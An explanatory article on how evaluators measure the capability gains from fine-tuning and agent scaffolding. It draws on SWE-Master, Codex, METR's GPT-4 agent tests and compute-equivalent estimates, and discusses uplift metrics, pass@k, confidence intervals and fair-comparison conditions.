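# Measuring how much fine-tuning and scaffolding add to an AI model's capability

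## What is compared and how a gain is calculated

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first phase of training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples or rewards. This changes its weights, the stored numbers that determine its output. They also surround the model with software, called a scaffold or harness, that lets it run commands, read files, keep notes and try again after an error. Either addition can let a model succeed at a task it would otherwise fail.

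Anyone who judges a model before fine-tuning or scaffolding is added needs to know how much these additions could improve it. This includes a developer deciding whether a release is safe, a government institute testing for dangerous abilities, and a company choosing what to pay for. To measure the improvement, called uplift, a tester runs the model with and without the addition on the same tasks and compares the scores. The tester has to decide which model to use as the baseline, how many attempts each side gets, and how to calculate the difference. An improvement that looks large under one set of decisions can disappear under another.

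### One system, layer by layer

In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that repairs software and reported its score after each stage of construction. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a report and the project's code and has to change the code. It solves the task only if the changed code passes both the tests that the bug had broken and the tests that already passed.

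The starting model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, has 32 billion weights, and its developer had already fine-tuned it to follow instructions. On its own, the model only produces text. The scaffold gives it three tools, which run commands in a terminal, view and edit files, and submit the finished change. At each turn, the model writes some reasoning and a tool call, and the scaffold executes the call and returns the output. This repeats until the model submits or reaches a turn limit, which was 150 in the final evaluation. With a scaffold of this kind, the starting model solved 6.2% of the tasks.

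Song and colleagues then applied supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked examples. They had two stronger models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, attempt thousands of practice problems in the scaffold. They kept the successful runs, discarded problems that those models always or never solved, and trained on about 60,000 examples, which raised the score to 57.8%. Next they applied reinforcement learning (RL), which here means fine-tuning that rewards answers that pass an automatic check. The model made four attempts at each practice problem, and training raised the probability of attempts that did better than the others. This raised the score to 61.4%.

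The last large gain came from having the agent attempt each task eight times and a separate model pick which attempt to submit, with no change to the agent's weights. Song and colleagues had trained the separate model to predict the outcome of the software tests. The score reached 70.8%, and perfect selection among the eight attempts would have raised it to 76.2%.

Researchers can also add tools without training the model. When Song and colleagues gave MiniMax-M2.1 a code-navigation tool like those in programmers' editors, its score rose from 68.4% to 70.4%, and GLM-4.7's rose from 66.2% to 67.6%.

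*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. It divides the harness into six parts: what the model observes, how the software assembles its context, the control loop, the available actions, the stored state, and the checks on its work. In SWE-Master, the three tools are the available actions, and the turn limit is part of the control loop. Guo and colleagues point out that a redesigned interface had already raised SWE-bench scores without a change of model.

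The SWE-Master results table lists the 6.2% score under a scaffold called OpenHands, whereas the later scores come from R2E-Gym, a lighter adaptation of OpenHands. The increase from 6.2% to 57.8% may therefore include a scaffold effect as well as a training effect. Training probably explains most of it, since the same table lists another fine-tuned version of the same starting model, tested in OpenHands, at 57.6%.

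### Which model is the base model

The base model is the model before the fine-tuning or scaffolding under study is added. But researchers use "base" for several different things, and the size of a gain depends on which one they mean.

Sometimes the base model is one that has only been pretrained. Some of SWE-Master's competitors started from such models. *SWE-Next* (2026) uses "base/student models" for instruction-tuned models, which have already learned to respond to requests. In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026), the "base" agents have already been through one round of fine-tuning and are ready for the next. A company announcing a product usually compares it with its own previous release.

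Each starting point measures something different. A comparison with the pretrained-only model measures the combined effect of all later training, including basics such as answering in the required format. The instruction-tuned model is the right starting point for someone who can already download it and wants to know what another month of work would add. A comparison with the previous release helps a customer decide whether to switch, but the new product may differ in size, pretraining data, fine-tuning and scaffold all at once, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of them. In SWE-Master, RL adds 3.6 percentage points over the model that entered the RL stage. The same final system scores 55.2 points higher than the instruction-tuned model, but only the 3.6 points are the contribution of RL.

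### Showing an ability and gaining one

A higher score can mean that the system now does reliably what the base model did occasionally, or that it does something the base model could not do. Elicitation, in the narrow sense, means getting a model to show ability it already has. If a tester reports 30% and a better prompt would have produced 45%, the elicitation gap is 15 percentage points.

Evaluators often use "elicitation" more broadly. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term for both "unlocking" and "enhancing" abilities. This guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Japan and the European Union. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats elicitation as a way to put an upper bound on what a model might achieve in use, whether by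 prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning. The broad sense is reasonable for a risk assessment because the testing team stands in for a person who might modify the model to do harm, and the harm is much the same whether the modification revealed an ability or created it. The distinction does matter when explaining where a gain came from.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, try to define the difference between eliciting a capability and creating one precisely. They ask whether the base model could produce a given answer within a finite budget of attempts, search and training. The budget must be finite because almost any string of text has some tiny probability under a language model, so almost any answer would be possible with unlimited attempts. Training counts as elicitation if it makes answers already within reach more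 frequent, and as creation if it brings new answers within reach.

Their mathematics shows how large a gain elicitation alone can produce. A common form of RL rewards good answers while penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. The best solution to that problem multiplies the starting probability p₀ of each answer y by a factor that grows with its reward R:

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

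Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that β is 0.2, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the base model answers some question correctly 1% of the time. Training multiplies the odds of a right answer, initially 1 to 99, by e⁵ (about 148), so the trained model is right 60% of the time. This is a sixtyfold improvement when each model gets a single attempt, but the base model would have a 63% chance of finding the answer at least once in 100 attempts.

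Whether this counts as a new ability depends on whether the budget allows 100 attempts. Li and Liu accept that reach is relative to a budget, and they offer no unique way to estimate it. They also argue that the name of the training method doesn't show whether an ability is new. Supervised fine-tuning imitates examples, but SWE-Master's examples came from stronger models and may have carried over strategies that the starting model would never have produced. RL, though associated with discovery, mostly redistributes probability among answers already within reach when the penalty is strong. Song and colleagues removed the penalty, so the point about RL does not directly apply to their system. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) uses learning theory to propose operational definitions that distinguish teaching a model from eliciting what it can already do.

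### Ways to state the same gain

Suppose a test has 100 tasks. The base model solves 30, the augmented system solves 45, and a stronger reference system, perhaps a newer model or a human expert, solves 60. At least five numbers can describe this result.

The difference is 45 − 30 = 15 percentage points, and the ratio is 45/30 = 1.5. The odds ratio divides successes per failure with the addition by successes per failure without it, which gives (45/55)/(30/70), or about 1.91. The cut in failures is 15 of the base model's 70, or about 21%. The gap recovered is the share of the distance from the base model to the reference that the addition closes, which is (45 − 30)/(60 − 30) = 50%.

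Applied to SWE-Master, the first four look like this:

| Step | Score before and after | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio | Cut in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.2% → 57.8% | 51.6 points | 9.3 | 20.7 | 55% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57.8% → 61.4% | 3.6 points | 1.06 | 1.16 | 9% |
| Choosing among eight attempts | 61.4% → 70.8% | 9.4 points | 1.15 | 1.52 | 24% |

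The ratio is most misleading when scores are low. A rise from 1% to 2% doubles the score but leaves 98% of tasks unsolved. When the starting score is zero, the ratio is undefined. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues fine-tuned models of the GPT-3 family on public code to make Codex, and tested them on 164 short programming problems. The GPT model solved none and Codex solved 28.8%. The difference of 28.8 percentage points is informative, but the ratio and odds ratio are undefined. Further fine-tuning on correct standalone functions raised the score to 37.7%, which is 1.3 times Codex's score.

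Near 100%, the difference and the ratio both make real progress look trivial. Going from 98% to 99% adds one point and gives a ratio of 1.01, but the system now fails half as often, which is what matters to someone who has to clean up after each failure. The cut in failures reflects this, but it comes out too low when some tasks are impossible to pass. If 10 of the 100 tasks in the worked example have broken scoring and nobody can pass them, the addition has removed 15 of 60 avoidable failures, or 25%, while a calculation that counts all 70 failures gives 21%. This error grows as the system approaches the highest achievable score.

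The odds ratio treats both ends of the scale alike, so a rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 98% to 99% both give about 2.02. This makes it convenient for comparing gains that start at different levels. However, readers tend to mistake it for a ratio of success rates and read 1.91 as "nearly twice as good" when the system solved 50% more tasks. The odds ratio computed from overall scores also shrinks when a test mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose the base model has a 10% chance on half the tasks and a 90% chance on the rest, and an addition triples the odds on every task. The chances rise to 25% and about 96%, but the overall score rises from 50% to about 61%, which gives an odds ratio of only 1.55.

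Gap recovered depends on the score of a third system, the reference. In the worked example, the same addition recovers 75% of the gap if the reference scores 50%, but only 25% if it scores 90%. If the reference scores barely better than the base model, the denominator is close to zero and the result can be almost anything. The measure works well where the reference is a natural limit, such as the score that perfect choice among a model's attempts would give. SWE-Master used a model to choose among attempts, which raised the score from 61.4% to 70.8%. Perfect choice would have given 76.2%, so this recovered about 64% of the gap. Chen and colleagues used a much cruder method, taking from 100 attempts the one to which the model itself assigned the highest average probability per token (a word or piece of a word). This raised the score from 37.7% to 44.5%. Perfect choice would have given 77.5%,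 so the method recovered about 17% of the gap.

### More than one attempt

Those limits of 76.2% and 77.5% are values of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a task, so pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt does. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so repeated attempts differ.

The obvious way to measure pass@8 is to make eight attempts at each task and see whether any succeeds, but the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues proposed making a larger number of attempts, n, counting the correct ones, c, and computing for each task

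pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible k-attempt selections that contain no correct answer. With 16 attempts of which 2 are correct, there are 12,870 ways to choose eight attempts, and 3,003 of them miss both correct ones. The estimate is 1 − 3,003/12,870, or about 0.77.

Chen and colleagues show that calculating pass@8 directly from the observed success rate, as 1 − (1 − 2/16)⁸ ≈ 0.66, is biased. Suppose the true chance of success per attempt is one in eight, which makes the true pass@8 0.656. The number of correct answers varies when a 16-attempt test is repeated many times, but the estimator averages exactly that value, while the direct calculation averages only about 0.574. Any single estimate can still be wrong. One correct answer in 16 would have given 0.5, and three would have given 0.9.

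The formula assumes that the attempts are independent draws from the model on the same task and that n is reasonably large relative to k. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes a misuse in which n is the number of software tests run on a single answer, which measures something else. Evaluators also have to estimate pass@k for each task before averaging, because averaging first hides differences between tasks. A model with a 50% chance of solving each task and a model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest both have a pass@1 of 50%. With eight attempts per task, the first scores 99.6% and the second still scores 50%.

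The best settings also change with k. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is, and for one of their smaller models Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since many attempts help only if they differ. Achieving the pass@k score in practice also requires someone who can recognise the right answer, which is realistic where unit tests exist. A user who receives one answer and has no tests gets only the accuracy of the system's selection method, which is lower. Researchers disagree about what pass@k shows about ability gained in training.

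### How sure one can be of the difference

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random draw from a much larger unseen collection, so that ordinary survey statistics apply. The standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the score on the whole collection, is √(p(1−p)/n) for a success rate p on n tasks. In the worked example it is 4.6 points for the base model and 5.0 for the augmented system. If the two systems had been tested on separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, or 6.8 points.

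The base model and the augmented system attempt the same tasks, so their results can be paired task by task. Suppose that, of 100 tasks, both solve 20, only the augmented system solves 25 (gained), only the base model solves 10 (lost), and neither solves 45. Score each gained task +1, each lost task −1 and all others 0. The average is 0.15, a gain of 15 percentage points. The variance is 35/100 − 0.15² = 0.3275, so the standard error is √(0.3275/100), or about 5.7 points. The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from about 4 to 26 points. Treating the two sets of results as independent would widen it to about 2 to 28 points.

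Pairing reduces noise because comparing the systems task by task removes the variation that comes from some tasks being hard for every system. It helps more when the systems agree on more tasks. If the augmented system had gained 15 tasks and lost none, the difference would still be 15 points, but the standard error would be only 3.6. The number of lost tasks is also worth publishing, because the net gain is little help to a user who depended on one of those ten.

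In SWE-Master, the score on 500 tasks rose from 57.8% (289 successes) to 61.4% (307) after the RL step. An unpaired comparison gives this 3.6-point difference a standard error of 3.1 points, so it could easily be chance. The standard error of a paired comparison depends on how many tasks the RL model gained (solved when the earlier model failed) and lost (failed when the earlier model succeeded), which the overall scores don't show. If it gained 38 tasks and lost 20, the standard error would be 1.5 points and the improvement would be fairly secure. If it gained 68 and lost 50, the standard error would be 2.2 points and the confidence interval would include zero.

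Several questions about one passage, or one question in ten languages, carry less information than the same number of unrelated questions, so treating them as unrelated understates the standard error. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated that way. SWE-bench Verified draws all its tasks from 12 projects, so a similar correction may well apply there. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation software understates standard errors by 40 to 60%.

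Randomness in the answers is a separate source of noise. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, one model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Repeated attempts at each task reduce this noise but not the noise due to the choice of tasks. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of repetitions could cut it by more than two thirds. Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks still count as 100 tasks, not 1,000. Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, because this changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variance between questions.

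The bootstrap is the usual tool for measures more complicated than a difference. The evaluator draws 100 tasks at random from the original 100, putting each back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. For each drawn task, the evaluator includes both systems' results. The evaluator then computes the ratio, the odds ratio or the gap recovered on this sample, repeats the procedure several thousand times, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. If tasks come in related groups, the evaluator draws whole groups. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for plain averages, for which the formulas suffice.

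The intervals can be wide. By a standard approximation, the ratio of 1.5 in the worked example has an interval of about 1.1 to 2.1. The gap recovered, 50%, has an interval of roughly 18% to 82%, even if the reference score of 60 is treated as exact. The US standards institute NIST has proposed a regression method that estimates the difficulty of each item and the performance of the models together. In a trial on 22 models and three benchmarks, it often gave more precise estimates of uncertainty than current techniques.

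### What a fair comparison holds equal

Statistical analysis cannot correct a comparison whose two sides were tested under different conditions. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated several well-known RL models under matched conditions in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, and found that some widely cited gains shrank substantially or disappeared. The two sides should match in six respects, apart from the addition under study.

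- Both systems need the same tasks in the same version. If fine-tuning data included the test questions, a higher score may reflect memory.
- The scorer must apply the same rules to both sides, including the rule for a missing answer. Tu and colleagues report that a 14-billion-weight Qwen model left 1,136 factual questions unattempted, and a version fine-tuned for reasoning only 102. On questions that both attempted, accuracy fell from 12.5% to 10.5%. A test that counts only correct answers could record such a change as progress.
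- The number of attempts should be equal. If a base model has a 30% chance on every task, a second attempt with a perfect judge lifts it to 51%, above the augmented system's 45% at one attempt.
- Tokens, turns and time should match too, since a system that may work for longer can check more of its own work. In SWE-Master, raising the limit from 25 turns to 150 improved the scores considerably, with little further gain beyond 125.
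- Tools have to match unless they are the addition under study. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) keeps the scaffold and the tool interface the same across its variants in order to isolate the effects of training and of inference methods. Song and colleagues blocked two commands that could have shown the agent the real repair in a project's history.
- Tuning effort is the easiest item to overlook. A team may spend weeks adjusting prompts for its own system and an afternoon on the base model, and published baselines are often too low for this reason. The International Network's guide asks evaluators to document each adjustment, the reason for it and its effect.

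These conditions can conflict. Identical settings are not always equally suitable, as the temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8 in Chen and colleagues' experiments show. A prompt that works for one model may work poorly for another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore separates scoring, which should always be comparable, from how answers are produced, which should depend on the test's purpose. If the purpose is to find out what a model can do, each model needs the conditions under which it performs best.

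Giving each system the same number of tokens suits someone who has a fixed budget and wants to know which system uses it better. It also avoids attributing the benefit of extra tokens to fine-tuning or scaffolding. But a strict limit can cut off a system trained to reason at length just before it reaches its answer, in which case the score reflects the limit rather than the system's capability. Letting each system use its best setting avoids this problem and comes closer to what a determined user would obtain, but it mixes the effect of fine-tuning or scaffolding with the effect of extra tokens.

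In SWE-Master, the agent solved 61.0% of the tasks after more training with the code-navigation tool, against 61.4% before, so its success rate did not improve. But it also used 24% fewer input tokens and 18% fewer turns, so a test with a tight budget might well have shown a gain. Song and colleagues caution that the extra training may partly explain these savings.

Tu and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the number of attempts for both systems, to show the whole range of budgets. Song and colleagues plotted a similar curve for turn limits, and the RL model stayed ahead of the version with only supervised fine-tuning. If one curve is always higher, the choice of budget changes the size of the gain but not which system is better. If the curves cross, the better system depends on the budget, so a single figure for the gain means little unless the budget is reported with it.

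## Gains expressed in training compute and in model generations

A gain of ten percentage points on one benchmark can represent a much larger improvement than the same gain on another, even when two systems run under equal conditions. In *Methodology*, the research organisation Epoch AI gives an example from its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which places both models and benchmarks on a single scale. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty on this scale, but a model that improves from 145 to 150 should go from 49% to 59% on WeirdML and from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

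The spread of difficulty within a benchmark explains this. A small improvement carries a model past many questions at once if they are all about equally hard, but past only a few if they range from easy to very hard. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes this as a trade-off, since a benchmark whose questions are similarly hard is very sensitive, but only within a narrow range of ability. Outside that range, models score close to 0% or 100%, so their scores barely distinguish them.

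Researchers have therefore looked for a common unit. Two early choices were training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) and the gap between one generation of models and the next.

### The compute-equivalent gain

Developers can usually raise a model's scores by training it with more compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used this as a yardstick. They defined the compute-equivalent gain of an addition as the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. They ran no experiments of their own and took their data from published papers on five kinds of addition:

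- tools, such as a calculator or a web browser that the model learns to use;
- prompting methods, such as showing the model a few solved examples;
- scaffolding, which organises the model's reasoning and passes information between copies of it;
- solution choice, in which the system generates several answers and selects one;
- data methods, which produce more or better material for fine-tuning.

Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p without the addition and p* with it. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, where C′ is the estimated training compute that a model without the addition would need to score p*.

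One of their cases concerns verifiers, models that choose among candidate answers, as in SWE-Master. Lightman and colleagues had trained one verifier only on whether final answers were right, and another on human judgements of each step of the reasoning. The second raised the score on a maths benchmark by about 8 percentage points over the first. To convert this into compute, Davidson and colleagues looked at a larger model that used the first kind of verifier. It had taken roughly 200 times more compute to train, and it scored 72% where the smaller model scored 52%. They assumed that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, so that multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points. If 20 points cost a factor of 200, then 8 points cost

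200^(8/20) ≈ 8.

On this estimate, the better verifier improved performance as much as about eight times more training compute would. Fine-tuning it took about 0.001% of the compute used in pretraining. Collecting the human labels required more resources, since 800,000 judgements at five seconds each would take more than 1,100 hours.

The result is very sensitive to the slope of the line. If 200 times more compute had raised the score by 10 points instead of 20, the same 8-point gain would have been equivalent to a 69-fold increase in compute. If it had raised the score by 40 points, the equivalent increase would have been about 3-fold. A large compute-equivalent gain can therefore mean either that the addition helps a great deal or that extra compute does little for that benchmark.

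For many additions, the published data gave only a lower bound on the gain. A GPT-3 model with about 6 billion weights, helped by a verifier that chose among 100 answers, beat a 175-billion-weight GPT-3 model without a verifier on school maths problems. The larger model had taken 26 times as much compute to train, so the verifier's gain was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute. Such a bound depends on which model sizes the developer happened to train. The figure of 26 also appears for prompting with solved examples because that comparison uses the same two GPT-3 models, and 9 and 67 recur in comparisons that use Google's PaLM models.

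### How far the headline figures hold

Most of the additions in the survey had a compute-equivalent gain above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Later summaries give slightly different figures. Epoch AI's web summary, which shares the survey's title, opens with gains of 5 to 20 times at less than 1% of the cost, but later gives a typical range of 5 to 30 times and one-time costs of up to 10%. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the gain at approximately 5 times, although the survey's figure of 5 was a lower bound for most additions.

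"Cost" here means the one-time compute for fine-tuning, excluding labour and the extra compute needed for each answer. Generating and rating 100 candidates took about 200 times as much compute per answer. LATS, an agent scaffold that searches through many possible sequences of actions, used about 80 times more compute on programming problems. Some of these gains would probably have been smaller if the base model had been given the same compute.

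The figures also apply only to particular benchmarks. Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use five tools, gained a factor of more than 20 on tests of facts and arithmetic but nothing on translation, although one of its tools was a translator. InstructGPT, which OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions, gained a factor of more than 3,900 when measured by how often people preferred its answers, but little or nothing on many standard language tests. Davidson and colleagues consider the preference figure too optimistic because OpenAI had trained InstructGPT specifically to produce answers people prefer. They also warn that researchers tend to publish results on the benchmarks where their method does well.

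Extrapolation produced the least believable estimates. For LATS on a question-answering benchmark, the scaling line used only two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose scores differed by 15 points and whose training compute differed by an estimated factor of 10. LATS scored 39 points above a simpler agent, so extending the line gave a gain equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(39/15), or about 400. Minerva was a PaLM model fine-tuned on scientific text that answered each problem several times and submitted its most common answer. Its gain was estimated as a factor of 1.2 million on hard maths problems and 6 on easier ones. Davidson and colleagues describe some of the Minerva estimates as implausibly high and suspect that the straight line does not fit.

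The models used for comparison can also distort the estimate. The definition assumes that developers train each model with the best balance of size and data for the compute they use. The largest PaLM model had too little data for its size, so its extra compute improved it less than it should have, which inflated any gain measured against it. With the PaLM models, chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step before answering, was equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 9 or more on several benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with results from newer Anthropic models on eight other benchmarks. Seven gave factors between 1.2 and 2. The eighth gave a meaningless value because the larger model had done worse than the smaller one. The second set of benchmarks was also less mathematical, so better training explains only part of the drop.

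Some abilities have no C′, because a language model on its own cannot run code or browse the web, however much compute goes into its training. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no figure for most agent scaffolds and suggested comparing agent designs with each other instead. This is a serious gap because these scaffolds are now among the most common additions.

An addition may help large models more than small ones, in which case its compute-equivalent gain changes with scale and depends on the direction of measurement. For example, a model might need 5 times as much compute to match its augmented version, a gain of 5, while an augmented model might need only a third of the original model's compute to match the original, a gain of 3. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which studies improvements to pretraining, expresses the gain as a function of compute, f(C). Training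 with the new method at compute C/f(C) matches the old method at compute C, so a single figure holds only for a stated C.

### Attempts to bring the figures up to date

If new additions kept appearing and their gains multiplied, a model could become far more capable after release. Eli and Joel, working with the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, extended the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues to estimate how fast such gains grow over time. They concluded that the data were insufficient and that experiments were needed, especially on how additions combine. Davidson and colleagues had suspected that two additions for the same task together give less than the product of their separate gains. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that additions after pretraining contribute a factor of 3 a year, and notes that nearly all the additions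 studied date from 2022 and 2023.

In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the same unit to reasoning training, a newer kind of fine-tuning that teaches a model, largely through RL, to work through a problem at length before answering. It replaced the straight line with an S-shaped curve, which levels off near 0% and 100%. It fitted the curve to earlier OpenAI models to estimate how much pretraining compute a model without reasoning training would need to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times more. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models, the estimated multiples ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

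Reasoning models score higher both because of their training and because they write longer answers. Epoch AI tried to separate the two effects using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking. The two contributed roughly equally, so if the total gain were a factor of 10, each would account for a factor of about 3. But the model wrote 10 to 20 times more text with extended thinking, and letting it think longer tended to increase the gain, so the split depends on how long it is allowed to think.

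The comparison also requires knowing the base model, which the developers had not disclosed. Epoch AI assumed that o1 came from GPT-4o and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. It could not do the calculation for Google's Gemini models because it had no estimates of their training compute. The gains also varied by benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's factor was four times higher on competition maths than on the science questions, and about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement from reasoning.

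### Gains measured in model generations

In March 2024, METR (formerly ARC Evals), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measured the gains more directly. It ran increasingly elaborate agents on the same tasks and compared the gains with the improvement from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

The test had 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming puzzles, repairs to broken servers, simple security exercises and questions that required web research. METR had not used any of these tasks to develop its agents. Each agent could spend 500,000 tokens on a task, which was enough for scores to level off.

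The first agent was the pretrained-only version of GPT-4 in a basic scaffold that let it run commands and Python code. METR put a worked demonstration in its prompt because the model had not been trained to follow instructions. This agent solved 5±2% of the tasks (95% confidence interval). In the same scaffold, the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30±6%. METR then improved the scaffold in stages, first adopting OpenAI's chat format, then adding tools for editing files, browsing and viewing images. Finally, it had the agent propose eight actions at every step and used a reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings to choose one. This last version solved 38±6%.

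| Agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Pretrained-only GPT-4, basic scaffold | 5±2% |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, basic scaffold | 30±6% |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, all tools and reward model | 38±6% |

OpenAI's fine-tuning added 26 points by METR's count (the rounded scores differ by 25). Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most elaborate scaffold added about as much, so the fine-tuning was worth roughly one model generation. METR's work on the scaffold added 8 points, or about a third of a generation, but the gain was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to raise an agent's capability dramatically once someone has competently fine-tuned the model for this kind of work. METR tested scaffolds again in 2026.

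METR gave reasons to think its estimates were too high. It chose tasks on which it expected these agents to differ, and included some task families only after a GPT-4 agent had solved at least one task in them. These choices may exaggerate the differences. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained-only model, and better prompts would have narrowed the 26-point gap.

Other reasons suggest that the estimates were too low. OpenAI had probably trained GPT-4 on work resembling these tasks, so there might be more room to improve more dangerous abilities. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service, which allowed only supervised fine-tuning, and it did not try several obvious techniques. It had also developed its scaffold mainly for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 Turbo might have scored higher if METR had put equal effort into a scaffold for it, which would make the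 gap between generations smaller and every gain larger relative to that gap.

The conclusion about scaffolds depends on how much training the developer has already done. SWE-Master's starting model could follow instructions but worked poorly as an agent until it had supervised fine-tuning. METR's result concerns models that had already been trained to work as agents.

A model generation is an intuitive unit, but it doesn't correspond to a fixed increase in training compute, and a newer model doesn't always take more compute to train. According to a September 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on further training a smaller model. Readers can therefore convert a gain of "one generation" into a factor of training compute only if they know which generation it refers to.

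### Why the order of adding matters

METR first measured the gain from OpenAI's fine-tuning (26 points), then the further gain from its own scaffold (8 points). It did not run the pretrained-only model in the better scaffold, and adding the two in the other order could have given a different split.

Suppose a base model scores 30 on a test. It scores 40 with a scaffold, 50 with fine-tuning, and 75 with both. If the scaffold is added first, it adds 10 points and fine-tuning adds 35. If fine-tuning comes first, it adds 20 points and the scaffold adds 25. The total gain is 45 points either way, but how much of it is credited to each depends on the order.

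The cause is an interaction, meaning that the scaffold's effect depends on the model it is applied to. In this example, fine-tuning and the scaffold together add 15 points more than the sum of their separate gains. Fine-tuning might, for example, teach the model to use tools it had mishandled. Switching to odds ratios doesn't remove the problem here, since the scaffold multiplies the odds of success by 1.56 before fine-tuning and by 3 after it.

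*Humains-Junior* (2025) reports results for all four combinations of fine-tuning and scaffolding for one small model, Phi-3.5-instruct, on a 500-item test of factual accuracy. The scaffold was a structure for the model's reasoning.

| | Neither | Scaffold only | Fine-tuning only | Both | Scaffold's gain if added first | Scaffold's gain if added second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 30 | 40 | 50 | 75 | 10 | 25 |
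| *Humains-Junior* | 55.0 | 58.5 | 55.0 | 72.7 | 3.5 | 17.7 |

Fine-tuning alone added nothing, and the scaffold alone added 3.5 points, which was not statistically significant. Together they added 17.7 points. Someone who tested each addition separately could have dismissed both. The result comes from a single model with 3.8 billion weights, so it shows that a large interaction is possible but not how common such interactions are.

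Published accounts often measure gains in a fixed order without discussing that choice. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) writes the final score as the starting score plus the gain from supervised fine-tuning plus the gain from RL, in that order. The sum is correct, but the RL term measures what RL adds to a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. RL applied directly to the starting model might add more or less.

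One remedy is to average over the possible orders, which in the worked example gives the scaffold 17.5 points and fine-tuning 27.5. The average treats both additions alike, but few decisions depend on it. A company that already has the fine-tuned model and is considering the scaffold needs to know the gain from adding it to that model, which is 25 points. Reporting all four scores lets each reader calculate the difference they need.

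### Capability indices and time horizons

The ECI offers a newer common unit. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method by fitting one statistical model to 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. Each AI model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

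A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Ho and colleagues needed no data on training compute for this step. The current index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, so only differences between models have meaning.

In principle, the formula converts a gain on any benchmark in the index into a change in capability, which equals the natural logarithm of the odds ratio divided by the benchmark's slope, α. A rise from 30% to 45% has an odds ratio of 1.91, whose logarithm is 0.65. This equals about 8 ECI points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and about 3 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the same rise equals about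 seven months of progress if it occurs on WeirdML and less than three if it occurs on ARC-AGI.

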